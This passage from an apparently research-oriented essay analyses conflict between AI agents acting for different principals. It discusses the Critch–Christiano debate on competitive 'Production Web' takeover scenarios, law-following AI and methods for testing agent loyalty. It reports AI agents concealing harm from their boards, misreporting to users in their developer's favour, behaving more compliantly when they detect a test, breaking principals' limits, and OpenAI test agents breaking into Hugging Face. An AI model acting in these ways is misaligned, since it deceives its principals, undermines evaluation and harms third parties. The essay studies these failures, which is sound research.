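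In the tree, unendorsed conflict happens only if an agent makes a serious bargaining mistake and consultation fails to catch it. How much protection consultation offers depends on how often these two failures have the same cause. Suppose agents make a serious mistake in 10 percent of disputes. If consultation misses 10 percent of those mistakes, 1 percent of disputes end in unendorsed conflict. But an agent that can't see the danger in its own threat can't warn its owner about it either. If consultation misses 80 percent of the mistakes for that reason, the figure rises to 8 percent.

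### Why asking first may not help

Consultation could fail in at least six ways. Earlier examples from the Center on Long-Term Risk illustrate three. A catastrophe may have left the principals dead or out of reach. They may approve of a war because their own AI advisers have corrupted their values. Or they may approve because a design mistake has left them no better option, as when two states have deployed agents that nobody can inspect. Instructions written in advance could deal with absent principals, for instance by telling an agent to offer a lottery if it gets no answer. Such instructions would not help the two states, whose agents consult them years after the design mistake was made.

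A conflict can also move too fast for anyone to respond. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't necessarily solve this. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch imagines two countries that each use AI to watch for attacks by the other. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, people monitor the systems and have public instructions to retaliate if the systems report an attack. In both versions, a system malfunctions and everyone dies.

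The people in Critch's second version had a chance to stop the war, but they knew only what a faulty system told them. An agent that is honestly wrong creates the same problem. If it believes a threat is safe, it will tell its principal so, and the principal will probably approve it.

Finally, principals may stop wanting their agents to check with them. A firm that reviews its agent's decisions every week may lose business to a firm that doesn't. A long exchange in the comments under Critch's post was mainly about whether a loyal agent could lead its principal to disaster this way.

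### The boards that wished the others would stop

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* tells several versions of a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs. The most automated companies make deals faster, so the others have to follow. In time these companies trade largely with each other, governments lose track of what they are doing, and even their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

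Software replaces managers first in one version of the story and engineers first in another, and in a third the banks automate themselves to keep up. All three end the same way because competition drives the outcome, whichever company takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's plans than to keep one member from getting there. He wants researchers to work on the competition as well as on individual AI systems, and considers both arguably necessary.

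Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the AI systems in these stories are simply misaligned with their users. Critch had written that the systems' true objectives were opaque products of training, which made the objection hard to reject. Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't discuss the situation openly with the board.

Critch replied with a more detailed scenario. At first, an automated chief executive and its board meet regularly to keep it on course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach a deal. Critch called this chief executive highly aligned because it is following the board's instruction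 to go faster.

Christiano disagreed. He wrote that keeping him "locally happy" while drifting away from what he really wanted was "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He accepted that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, but he thought the systems in the stories could do something much better for their principals, knew it, and didn't care.

That is a fair description of a chief executive that conceals the harm it is doing. It fits Critch's revised story less well, where the chief executive warned the board and the board overruled it. If it keeps the board informed and would resume the meetings on request, it hasn't been disloyal. But the revised story lacks a good reason why such an agent wouldn't also try to arrange the deal that all the boards want. Another commenter asked about this, and suggested that many automated chief executives would independently take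 such a plan to their boards and then to other companies.

Kosoy similarly pointed out that people could ask aligned agents that are bad at cooperating to design better ones. She argued that the agents would even have a reason to rebuild themselves if they saw a small probability that others would do the same. The earlier choice between readable and unreadable agents suggests when this holds. If rebuilding lowers an agent's payoff by *c*, and two rebuilt agents gain 2 each by sharing research, rebuilding is worthwhile when the chance that the other agent will also rebuild is above *c*/2. That threshold is 1 percent when *c* is 0.02 and 50 percent when *c* is 1. An agent in the middle of a dispute may also not have time to rebuild. Kosoy thought these questions needed more research.

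#### How strong is the competition?

Part of the disagreement was about economics. Christiano thought that caring about people would cost a company very little. He estimated that someone who saved 95 percent of their income in a world where the average was 99 percent would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which makes his point stronger.)

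Critch worried about small advantages that accumulate. In his scenario, part of one society comes to care only about efficiency and makes that society more productive. A rival society copies it to keep up. The efficient parts of both societies then cooperate with each other better than the societies do, and slowly take over. Christiano asked for an example, arguing that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would only fall behind. Critch replied that companies could still make deals that benefited both. He and Christiano did not settle the matter.

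#### Advisers who would warn their leaders

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the exchange, thought governments would step in and that a handful of powers could force a slowdown. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about 40 percent of the world's economic output, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. If the leaders of these powers had aligned advisers, the advisers would tell them that unregulated competition was likely to kill them along with everyone else, and there are few enough leaders to negotiate. Shulman concluded that reasonably effective alignment of each AI system with its own principal would remove most of the risk. He allowed that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10 percent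 chance this century that competing societies would give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

Clifton replied by describing a hypothetical war in which each step seems for the best to everyone involved. Two countries' leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing that the systems are extremely good at making them. The systems are mostly intent-aligned but bad at bargaining. They commit to retaliating at the slightest provocation, tell their leaders they have done so, and persuade them in good faith that this is the safest strategy. Once something triggers the commitments, either the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that leaving the AI systems in charge is still their best chance.

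Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the danger, so leaders shouldn't usually be surprised by a war. Clifton answered that leaders might see the systems outperform people at many other tasks and assume they were good at bargaining too. States have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did know how badly their systems bargained, that might be because researchers had already learned to test for it.

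Clifton's story shows that a war can be unendorsed without either agent being disloyal. It doesn't show that this is likely, and Shulman's doubts are reasonable. But accurate forecasts might not prevent the war, because leaders who knew the odds might still take the risk, like the owner who knowingly accepted a 10 percent chance of a boycott. If they did, good advice would have changed who was responsible for the war.

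### What "aligned" meant to each of them

The participants were partly talking past each other.

| | What an aligned agent does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Critch** | Follows its principal's instructions and satisfies it, to a greater or lesser degree, given the competition | Small departures add up, and principals fail to agree on limits |
| **Christiano** | Tries to do what its principal really wants, even when the principal can't check | It bargains badly |
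| **Kosoy** | Pursues the goals of its own user | Agents with different users interact inefficiently |
| **Shulman** | Tries to help its principal and doesn't lie to it | Leaders knowingly take enormous risks |
| **Clifton** | Tries to do what its principal wants, at least for the most part | It misjudges a threat and persuades its principal in good faith |

Critch objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. He pointed out that multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, whereas 1 stays 1. Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but considered the companies in the Production Web very poorly aligned.

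A later commenter gave an example that makes the degree of alignment explicit. Two AI systems each give 90 percent weight to human values and 10 percent to controlling resources, and both have been trained to play Nash equilibria. If their only equilibrium is a ruthless competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable, they destroy what people value despite being nearly aligned. The commenter noted that others in the discussion probably had in mind an agent that chooses whatever a well-informed person would rate highly. Such an agent would avoid that equilibrium unless people wanted it.

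Whether the automated chief executive is aligned also depends on how we define "what the principal wants." If it means the board's order to cancel the meetings, the chief executive is aligned when it cancels them. If it means the board's current preference, the chief executive is still aligned as long as the board would rather keep up than fall behind, but it has to resume the meetings if the board changes its mind. If it means what the board would want on reflection, the chief executive should at least tell the board that a deal with the other companies might be possible, and offer to pursue one. A chief executive that knew about this possibility and kept quiet would not be aligned in this sense, even if the board never complained.

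Even on the reflective reading, some unendorsed conflicts aren't failures of intent, because an agent can sincerely try to serve its principal's reflective interest and still bargain badly. The four premises therefore hold on all three readings, but the number of conflicts they explain depends on the reading. If "wants" refers to the order, aligned agents can cause every conflict that follows from an order the principal gave in anger. If it refers to the reflective interest, an agent that knows the order was a mistake and carries it out without saying so isn't aligned. The conflicts that aligned agents still cause then come mostly from poor judgment or from situations with no better option.

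### Which part failed

The next table assigns some typical cases to the failure that seems most important in each.

| Case | Main failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Training makes an agent spiteful, though its owner isn't** | Intent | Stop rewarding agents for beating each other |
| **A chief executive hides the harm it is doing from its board** | Intent | Better alignment methods and independent audits |
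| **An agent refuses every offer because it took "concede nothing" literally** | Capability: it misread its principal | Better preference learning, and asking before refusing |
| **Two loyal agents both commit to demanding 60** | Capability: they bargained badly | A clause that settles clashing demands by lottery |
| **Two states' agents can't prove anything to each other** | System design | Make agents open to inspection before deploying them |
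| **Two owners hold grudges that survive reflection** | The principals' motives | Mediation, and legal limits on how they may fight |
| **A state orders an invasion** | The principal's motives | Deterrence and international pressure |
| **Each board cancels its meetings because the others have** | Agreement among principals | A rule that binds every company at once |

Developers can sometimes prevent even a failure of intent without completely solving alignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes several AI systems that each guard a vault, with the developers keeping whichever earns the highest reward. A system can win by lowering the others' rewards, so it may come to want to harm them. The developers might not know how to make the systems truthful, but they could still stop making them compete. They would have to do this early in training, before a system starts behaving well only to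 satisfy its trainers.

Most real conflicts would belong in more than one row. The lawsuit between the two patent firms wastes 40 in total, and the fault tree suggests that either better bargaining or a call to the owners would have prevented it. In the exchange with Christiano, Critch mentioned the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each contribution with the average of what it adds across every possible order of contributions. If either fix would have saved the whole 40, each gets 20. If the owners would have caught the problem only half the time, a call alone saves 20 on average. Better bargaining then gets 30 (the average of 40 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second), and the call gets 10.

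These figures measure how much each fix contributes but not its cost, so a telephone call may well be the better investment even if it gets only a quarter of the credit.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a failure of intent alignment, because whatever the agents were trying to do, it wasn't what OpenAI wanted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of the agents had joined the attack. Better cooperation among them would only have made it more effective. They all had the same principal, so the attack didn't result from a failure to reach a deal with another principal's agent, and a lottery clause or a treaty between principals would not have prevented it.

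### Agents that obey the law

An agent that is loyal and bargains well does not restrain a principal who wants to fight, and may even help them do it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws as well as serve their principals. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that agents should obey the law even when told not to, and that governments should verify that they do before giving them official powers.

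O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* defines a law-following AI as one that complies with some defined set of rules made by humans, so the proposal doesn't require obedience to every law. A commenter objected that an AI which follows human preferences would already obey any law that was obviously a good idea. That might be true of an AI that served everyone, but an agent that serves one principal follows that principal's preferences, and a principal that wants to invade another country won't want to obey the law against invasion.

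O'Keefe has also explained why faithful agents could weaken the courts. Suppose a court orders firm A's owner to have her agent hand over some documents. She gives the instruction but hopes the agent will ignore it. An agent that follows only her words, the crudest of Gabriel's readings, helps the court by handing the documents over. An agent that follows her real intentions, her informed preferences or her interests may keep them. She might then avoid punishment, since being unable to comply is usually a defence against contempt of court. If the court rejected that excuse, she would have a reason to want the agent to obey.

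A duty to obey the law could also help principals who want to cooperate. In the research dilemma, each firm gains 1 by withholding, whatever the other does. If both sign a contract to share, and a court detects one breach in five, the penalty has to be above 5 to deter cheating. An agent that keeps contracts because the law requires it would share even if no court could detect a breach. But firm B still has to verify that firm A's agent has this duty. If only one agent does, its owner shares, gets nothing, and has to hope that the court detects the other firm's breach.

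But the law doesn't prevent every unendorsed conflict. The patent lawsuit was legal, so two law-abiding agents could have filed it. The law can also block an agreement. Critch mentioned antitrust law as a reason his boards might fail to reach a bargain, and a law-following chief executive might have to refuse a deal with competitors to slow down, even if every board wanted it. And no court reliably enforces the law between states.

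There are also open questions about how the idea would work. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies the framework's central innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, and critically examines the legal basis and technical feasibility of doing so. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as only a first step. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars and is not intended to present a consensus.

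In *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, Nay wants AI systems to follow shared values as well as the law, with people determining those values through democratic deliberation and regularly updating them. The order matters in this proposal because if developers solve intent alignment first, the people who control aligned agents gain a great deal of power and have a reason to obstruct any later attempt to make those agents serve society as a whole.

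That is a serious concern about a principal who wants to dominate others. Shared values are less clearly the right remedy for the two patent firms. An agent that cared equally about both firms would have no reason to prefer 60 to 50, but neither owner would want it as her negotiator. A rule against destructive tactics would let each agent keep working for its owner.

### Aligned with whom

So far, a principal has meant someone an agent acts for. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include people whom an AI system affects as well as those who build or use it. On this view, the question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. Misalignment can arise because the system has the wrong objective, because people can't see or verify what it is doing, or because it serves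 some principals and leaves others worse off. Fixing one of these problems doesn't guarantee progress on the other two.

The part about information helps explain some of the cases above. Economists have long known that a principal who delegates a task can get a bad result even when the agent shares her goals, because she knows less than it does. LaCroix lists three such gaps. The principal may be unable to judge an agent's abilities before hiring it, as when Clifton's leaders misjudged their military systems. She may be unable to observe what it does, like a board that has cancelled its meetings. Or she may see what it did but be unable to prove it in court.

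Whether the agent that carries out the invasion is misaligned depends on who counts as a principal. If only the invading state does, the obedient agent is intent-aligned, and the leaders who gave the order are to blame. If the neighbour's citizens do too, the same agent is badly misaligned, because it serves one group by harming another. LaCroix concludes that alignment is ultimately a problem of governance that engineering alone can't solve, because institutions have to decide whose interests count.

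That conclusion seems right for the invasion on either definition. It is less helpful for the agent that became spiteful in training, where everyone agrees about whose interests count and the developers need a better training method. Under the broad definition, harming anyone counts as misalignment, so an engineer who hears that the invader's agent is misaligned may spend a long time looking for a fault in an agent that did exactly what the invader's leaders wanted.

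## How to test for unendorsed conflict between AI agents

The simplest way to study conflict between AI agents is to let them deal with each other and count how often they defect, sue or attack. But this count mixes unendorsed conflicts with chosen ones. If 40 out of 100 patent disputes end in court, some owners may hold lasting grudges and have got what they wanted, while others would be appalled. The count can also include defections that weren't mistakes. In the research dilemma, withholding was the best move for each owner, whatever the other agent did.

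A low count of conflicts can also mislead, because an agent can avoid conflict by conceding everything. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested agents that negotiate refunds, bills and deposits for a person, and checked whether they respected her limits, got her approval when necessary and kept her secrets. In nearly half of the agreements across 17 models, the agent broke at least one of these duties. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online marketplace where a buyer and seller can both confirm a sale of something the seller never owned. A test that counted only peaceful deals would record both kinds of failure as successes.

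### What a test has to establish

Researchers first need to know what the principals want. The easy way is to assign them preferences. In one task in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), the agent receives a function that assigns a value to each possible meeting time for its principal, and the other side's preferences are reversed. Researchers can then work out which outcomes each side prefers, but no real person holds these preferences.

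The alternative is to ask people. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the AI model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they would buy and sell, and at what price. Agents then traded the employees' real belongings for them. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Researchers testing for conflict would also have to ask how people feel about fighting, because someone with a grudge might name the same price as someone without one.

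The next step is to check whether each agent was faithful to its instructions. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car for someone who will accept as little as $12,000 and wants this kept secret. The agent could fail her by revealing the figure, hinting that she is eager to sell, or accepting a final offer of $11,500. It could also be so guarded that it refuses to summarise her own notes for her. Li and Shi measure excessive refusal separately, because an agent that refused everything would never leak a secret. In a dispute, giving in too easily can hide a conflict the principal would have chosen, and refusing too much can start one she didn't want.

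Liu's method gives each agent precise limits. The agent may accept good offers on its own, must ask its principal about middling ones, and must never go below a minimum. In 30 percent of the situations, the principal raises this minimum partway through, so an agent that keeps using the old minimum may accept too little. A program can detect such breaches from the negotiation record.

Liu also counts it as a breach if an agent reveals its principal's minimum, because the other side then offers only that. *Loyal Agents* (2026) similarly defines loyalty in terms of controlling information. But a test of conflict shouldn't treat every disclosure as disloyal. In the earlier patent gamble, firm B's agent could have prevented some lawsuits by proving what they would cost B, and B would have lost nothing. Disclosure is disobedience only if the principal forbade it or would have forbidden it.

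Some unfaithful behaviour is harder to detect. A paper by Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, summarised in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, found that models' own values can influence the information they give users, and that the models mostly don't disclose this. For example, when a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than in OpenAI. An agent with a similar bias could overstate its owner's chances in court and lead her into a lawsuit while obeying all her orders. Researchers could test for this by swapping the two firms' names and changing nothing else in the file.

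They also need to show that an outcome better for every principal existed and that the agents could have found it. Liu tests this with a simple rule-based agent that has only the information the tested models have. In a tenth of the scenarios no acceptable deal exists, and the agent should walk away. The rule-based agent behaved faithfully and reached the right outcome in 92 percent of the test scenarios, so most of them were solvable. Liu wrote its rules with some knowledge of how the scenarios were generated, so it is more of an upper limit than a fair competitor.

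Finally, each principal has to give her verdict three times. Before the dispute, she should see her agent's orders and the likely results, including the chance of a fight, and say whether she accepts them. She should judge the result once she knows it, and again after time to think, with the full record, including what the other side would have accepted. If she approved the risk beforehand and regrets only the loss, she made a gamble that went badly. If both principals reject the conflict all three times, it is clearly unendorsed. Measures of the principals' losses, such as welfare regret, can't replace these verdicts.

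### Four controls

#### Spiteful principals

If agents represent their principals faithfully, conflict should depend on what the principals want. Researchers can check this by giving the principals different amounts of spite. The earlier model of spiteful patent owners, in which *a* measures how much an owner values the other's losses, makes specific predictions:

| Spite of A's owner | Spite of B's owner | Shares for A that both accept | What faithful, competent agents should do |
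|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 to 70 | Settle |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | About 43 to 57 | Settle, with less room for error |
| 3 | 0 | 60 to 70 | Settle on terms that favour A |
| 2 | 2 | None | Go to court |

If the agents go to court equally often in every row, they are probably following their own habits. The third row is especially useful because a settlement is still possible even though one owner is very spiteful. Agents that go to court there may be reacting to hostile language in their instructions. The last row assumes that the agents can only split the income or sue, since both owners would rather let the patent lapse than go to court.

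A model might also settle in the last row because its developer trained it not to help people harm each other. That may be a good thing, but the same training could keep it out of conflict in the other rows, regardless of how well it bargains.

Researchers can change agents' instructions while keeping everything else the same, as Wang and colleagues do. They run a market of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, save its state, and continue copies for another week. Depending on the copy, 20 of the agents get ordinary instructions, pressure from sales targets and deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders. These 20 agents keep their possessions and histories in every copy. Researchers could save a patent dispute in the same way and change only how spiteful the owners are.

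#### A perfect executor

Researchers can also replace an agent with a simple program that carries out its orders exactly. If the conflict disappears, the original agent probably caused it by departing from its orders. If it continues, the cause may be the orders or the other agent.

This test works only if the orders are clear enough to program. Even then, if a program that perfectly follows "concede nothing" ends up in court, that doesn't show the owner wanted a lawsuit. One of Liu's rule-based agents never concedes, and the other side walked away from it in 97 percent of scenarios.

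#### Consultation

In Project Deal, agents could not contact their principals once trading began. In Liu's test, an agent can use one turn to consult its simulated principal, who approves any offer at or above her current minimum. Running the same dispute under both rules would show how many conflicts consultation prevents.

However, an agent that doesn't see a conflict coming has no reason to consult its principal. A third version should therefore stop the agent before it does anything irreversible and let its principal decide. If optional consultation changes nothing but compulsory consultation prevents the lawsuit, the agent failed to recognise when it needed help. The principal should get the agent's own summary in some runs and the complete file in others, because a misleading summary can lead her to approve a conflict she would reject if she had seen the file.

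#### Binding conditional offers

The last control lets agents make conditional offers, such as "I will accept 50 if you do", and the simulator enforces any resulting agreement. The agents in the research dilemma could use such offers to share their research, and the patent agents could use them to adopt the lottery clause. If a conflict disappears under this control, the agents were able to cooperate and lacked only a way to make a binding agreement.

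Researchers should let agents make binding conditional offers but not binding unconditional demands. Otherwise both patent agents might commit to demanding 60 before hearing from each other, and the control could cause more lawsuits than it prevents.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical test, researchers run 100 disputes, each between two agents with different principals, and 40 end in conflict. In 10 of these, an agent disobeyed its principal. In another 5, no available outcome was better for both principals than conflict. The researchers rerun the remaining 25 with binding conditional offers, and 15 end peacefully. They then allow consultation in the other 10, and 6 of those end peacefully too.

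| Conflicts | Finding | What it allows the researchers to say |
|---|---|---|
| **40** | All conflicts | How often these agents fought in these disputes |
| **10** | An agent disobeyed | The agents were sometimes unfaithful |
| **5** | No available outcome was better for both | The conflicts look chosen, if the principals would keep their preferences on reflection |
| **15** | Binding offers brought peace | These agents could have settled if they had been able to bind themselves |
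| **6** | Consultation brought peace | The principals could have prevented these conflicts if their agents had asked them |
| **4** | Neither change helped | The cause is still unknown |

The researchers can therefore say that up to 25 of the 100 disputes ended in unendorsed conflict between obedient agents. They say "up to" because they haven't yet asked the principals. If the principals in 3 of those disputes knowingly accepted the risk and would accept it again, they endorsed the policies that led to conflict, and the figure falls to 22.

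The 10 conflicts involving disobedience may well be unendorsed too, but they don't show that loyal agents fight, and they may not even show that disobedience causes fights. If 4 of them still happen when a perfect executor replaces the disobedient agent, something else was enough to cause those 4.

The researchers also shouldn't call the last 4 conflicts chosen. They know that a better outcome was available in each dispute, but not why the agents missed it. The agents may have followed incompatible ideas of fairness, or the principals may have approved the conflict because they misunderstood it.

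#### Three reruns that could change the result

AI models often behave differently when they face the same situation twice, so some of the conflicts might have disappeared by chance. The researchers should also rerun the 25 disputes without changing anything. If 5 end peacefully, then about 5 of the 15 would probably have ended by chance, and binding offers ended about 10.

They should also rerun the 60 disputes that ended peacefully the first time. An agent with new powers to commit may use them badly, and 8 of these disputes, say, might now end in conflict. The total number of conflicts would then have fallen by only 7, even before allowing for chance.

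Finally, they should test consultation on all 25 conflicts, not only on the 10 that binding offers failed to prevent. Suppose consultation by itself would have prevented 12 of the 25, including 6 that binding offers also prevented. Then only binding offers would have prevented 9 conflicts, only consultation would have prevented 6, either would have prevented another 6, and neither would have prevented the other 4. The original table shows consultation preventing only 6 conflicts, half the true number, because the researchers tried it second.

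A sample of 100 disputes is small. If the disputes were independent draws from a larger set, 25 unendorsed conflicts would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 17 to 35 percent. That rate would apply only to disputes like the ones the researchers wrote. They could raise it by including more disputes in which promises are hard to enforce.

### Measuring traits that lead to conflict

Testing agents in full disputes shows how often they fight, but a developer also wants to know which traits to change. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes how the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to study such traits. The center was mainly concerned that advanced AI systems might deliberately create suffering on an enormous scale during a conflict. Nobody can yet simulate such a conflict realistically, so the center planned to look for traits that would make one more likely.

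Taylor divides these traits into three groups:

- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as the ability to act autonomously or to fight on a large scale. The Center expected other organisations to test for most of these.
- **Missing beneficial capabilities**, such as the ability to find solutions that benefit everyone, or to design safeguards like surrogate goals.
- **Harmful tendencies**, such as making large threats, escalating disputes or punishing wrongdoers too harshly. This group includes preferences for spite, revenge and risk.

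Taylor mainly proposes observing what models do, since methods for examining their internal workings are still immature. A single hostile reply isn't enough to show that a model is spiteful. By Taylor's definition, a model has a preference only if, in a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones, it chooses actions it believes will bring about a particular result. Researchers also have to distinguish excessive punishment from useful behaviour that resembles it, such as deterring theft.

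Taylor suggests checking a measurement by comparing it with other measurements of the same trait. If two disagree, researchers can find out which better predicts what the model does in new situations. They can also make small changes to the wording and search for cases where the test gives the wrong answer.

Measurement would also help researchers find out where the traits come from. They could reward models for beating each other, add stories about spiteful people to the training data, or tell models to behave "strategically", and then measure how the traits change. In one experiment that Taylor describes, a researcher trains a model on examples in which it helps a spiteful user, and then tests whether it stays spiteful without such a user. The result would help distinguish chosen from unendorsed conflict. An agent that is spiteful only when its principal is may be representing her faithfully,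 but an agent that stays spiteful when it works for someone else could start a conflict that its new principal doesn't want.

Taylor thinks this work would make the most difference for systems that aren't fully intent-aligned. A fully aligned system would want to remove a trait its operator disliked, while an operator who liked the trait would not want developers to suppress it. This argument is stronger for spite than for missing capabilities, because a loyal agent that can't tell its demand will clash with another agent's may not know it has anything to fix.

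The agenda measures the agents, not what their principals would endorse, so it would need the other parts of the test to separate unendorsed from chosen conflict. Taylor is fairly uncertain whether methods developed on current models will work on much more advanced ones, but is more confident that the work will build the researchers' skills.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's empirical work has since shifted from evaluating these traits to understanding and steering how they emerge, according to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*. The work now also covers motives for causing suffering outside conflict.

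The Center on Long-Term Risk plans narrower tests of how models handle safe Pareto improvements. It wants to know whether models suggest such improvements when they are clearly advisable, whether they understand what counts as one, and whether they are overconfident about questions that experts dispute. It also plans to test whether a model making a high-stakes decision looks into these options before committing, if it has enough time and the right tools. The tests would start with ordinary chats, then move to negotiations between agents and later to richer simulations.

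Some of these tests involve a user who asks for a commitment that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement. A model that simply complies may be leading its principal towards a conflict she would reject, so the test should record whether the model warned her and whether she would have changed her mind. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes in more detail the planned workflow and what should count as an unambiguous failure. The Center focuses on narrow failures partly because a broader attempt to change how models bargain might delay helpful commitments.

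### What could make the results misleading

#### Simulated principals

Wang and colleagues' traders act for invented people whose descriptions a language model wrote. Liu's principal is a program with fixed rules. These simulated principals are adequate for checking whether an agent obeyed, but they can't think about a grudge for a month and find that they no longer care about it. Any judgment they give "on reflection" is one that the researchers programmed or a language model made up.

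Using a language model to play the principal could bias the result. Models trained to be agreeable might disown grudges that many people would keep, which would make too many conflicts look unendorsed. Using real people avoids this bias, but the results may not generalize. Project Deal's participants were volunteers from a single company, each with $100 to spend, and how they felt about the sale of a second-hand bicycle may not predict how people would feel about a bitter lawsuit.

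#### Judging by another model

Researchers often use language models to judge whether an agent misbehaved. Li and Shi report that three such judges agreed on all 60 cases, but Li and Shi had chosen cases with clear answers. A test of conflict will raise harder questions, such as whether an agent disobeyed its owner by refusing 48 when she wanted "about half". People should check a sample of these judgments, and the researchers should report how much the total depends on which model is the judge.

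#### Payoffs that sound like orders

Researchers may use a prompt such as "you get 60 if you win and 30 if you go to court" to describe what the principal wants, but a model may read it as an order to get the highest score or to beat the other player. The resulting conflict would then come partly from how the researchers described the dispute.

Testers could present the same preferences as points in a game, as sums of money, and as a letter from an owner who wants a fair settlement. If the rate of conflict changes a lot between versions, the test is measuring reactions to wording. The effect of instructions is also hard to predict. In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for in their interviews.

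#### Models that recognise a test

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) raises the concern that models may notice an evaluation and deliberately act more compliant. A model that notices a test of conflict might settle every dispute. But it might instead conclude that the dispute is only a game and fight harder because nobody will get hurt. Researchers therefore can't assume that the real rate of conflict is higher than the measured one.

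The spite control can reveal some of this, since a model that settles to make a good impression may also settle on behalf of principals who truly want to fight. More realistic scenarios would help too. Hammond and colleagues call for studies comparing tests and simulations of several interacting agents with real use, which would show directly whether agents behave differently when the stakes are real.

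#### Verdicts after the event

In the earlier gamble, firm A's owner might regret her agent's demand only because she lost in court, or she might misremember how she felt about the risk beforehand. Researchers should therefore record her first judgment before the negotiation starts, and ask other people in her position to judge the same decision without telling them how it turned out.

They also need to show her what else she could have had. In Project Deal, participants ranked the results of four versions of the market before learning which one was real. In two of these versions, some people were represented by a weaker model, which got them worse prices on average. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one of these versions and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. Some may have had good reasons other than price, but their ratings of individual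 deals were also about equally favourable for both models. A principal could be just as content with a lawsuit if nobody told her that the other side had been willing to settle.

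## What experiments with AI agents have shown so far

Researchers have run many experiments in which language models share resources, bargain or fight. None of the studies below runs the full test described in the previous section. Agents acted for real principals only in studies where they could trade or bargain but not fight. We therefore know a fair amount about when agents fail to cooperate, but very little about which failures a real principal would reject.

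Three findings are easy to confuse. An agent may break its instructions, which is a failure of intent alignment or competence. Several agents may each follow their instructions and produce a result that is bad for all of their principals. Or an agent that researchers put in a contest may fight to win, which is weak evidence of unendorsed conflict because a principal who enters a contest may want the agent to do that.

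### Agents that maximise their own points

Early work on language models often had agents share a resource. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, agents play fishermen who share a stock of fish. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the agents alternate between fishing and talking for up to 12 months, and the game ends early if the stock collapses. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues report that smaller models consistently exhausted the stock despite good intentions.

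Agents in a similar game did better two years later. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents share a pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to the original $120, so each agent can take $15 a round without shrinking the pool. Agents with equal power kept the pool nearly full. As power became more unequal, the pool collapsed earlier and more often.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied how much agents contribute to a common fund. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents each received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Every contributed token grew to 1.6 tokens, which the group shared equally. Each agent also had 20 tokens for a second stage, in which members of one type of group could reward or punish each other. Without rewards or punishments, each agent would end a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

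Llama-3.3-70B, a model not specially trained to reason, contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4, and 69 percent of the time it gave a quarter of its tokens or less. This difference is the basis for the claim that reasoning makes models free-ride. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, never gave that little at its medium reasoning setting.

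An agent can be quite generous and still take part in a destructive conflict. At its highest level, o3-mini contributed 12.6 tokens on average but ended up with only 37, less than if nobody had contributed. Punishment presumably explains the loss, since each punishment takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the victim.

The researchers deliberately gave the agents no goal in the prompts, to see the models' own tendencies. For our purposes, this is the main weakness, because without a goal we can't say whether a free-riding agent served its principal well.

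*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in four social dilemmas and told each one to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) and two weaker models. The newer models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected.

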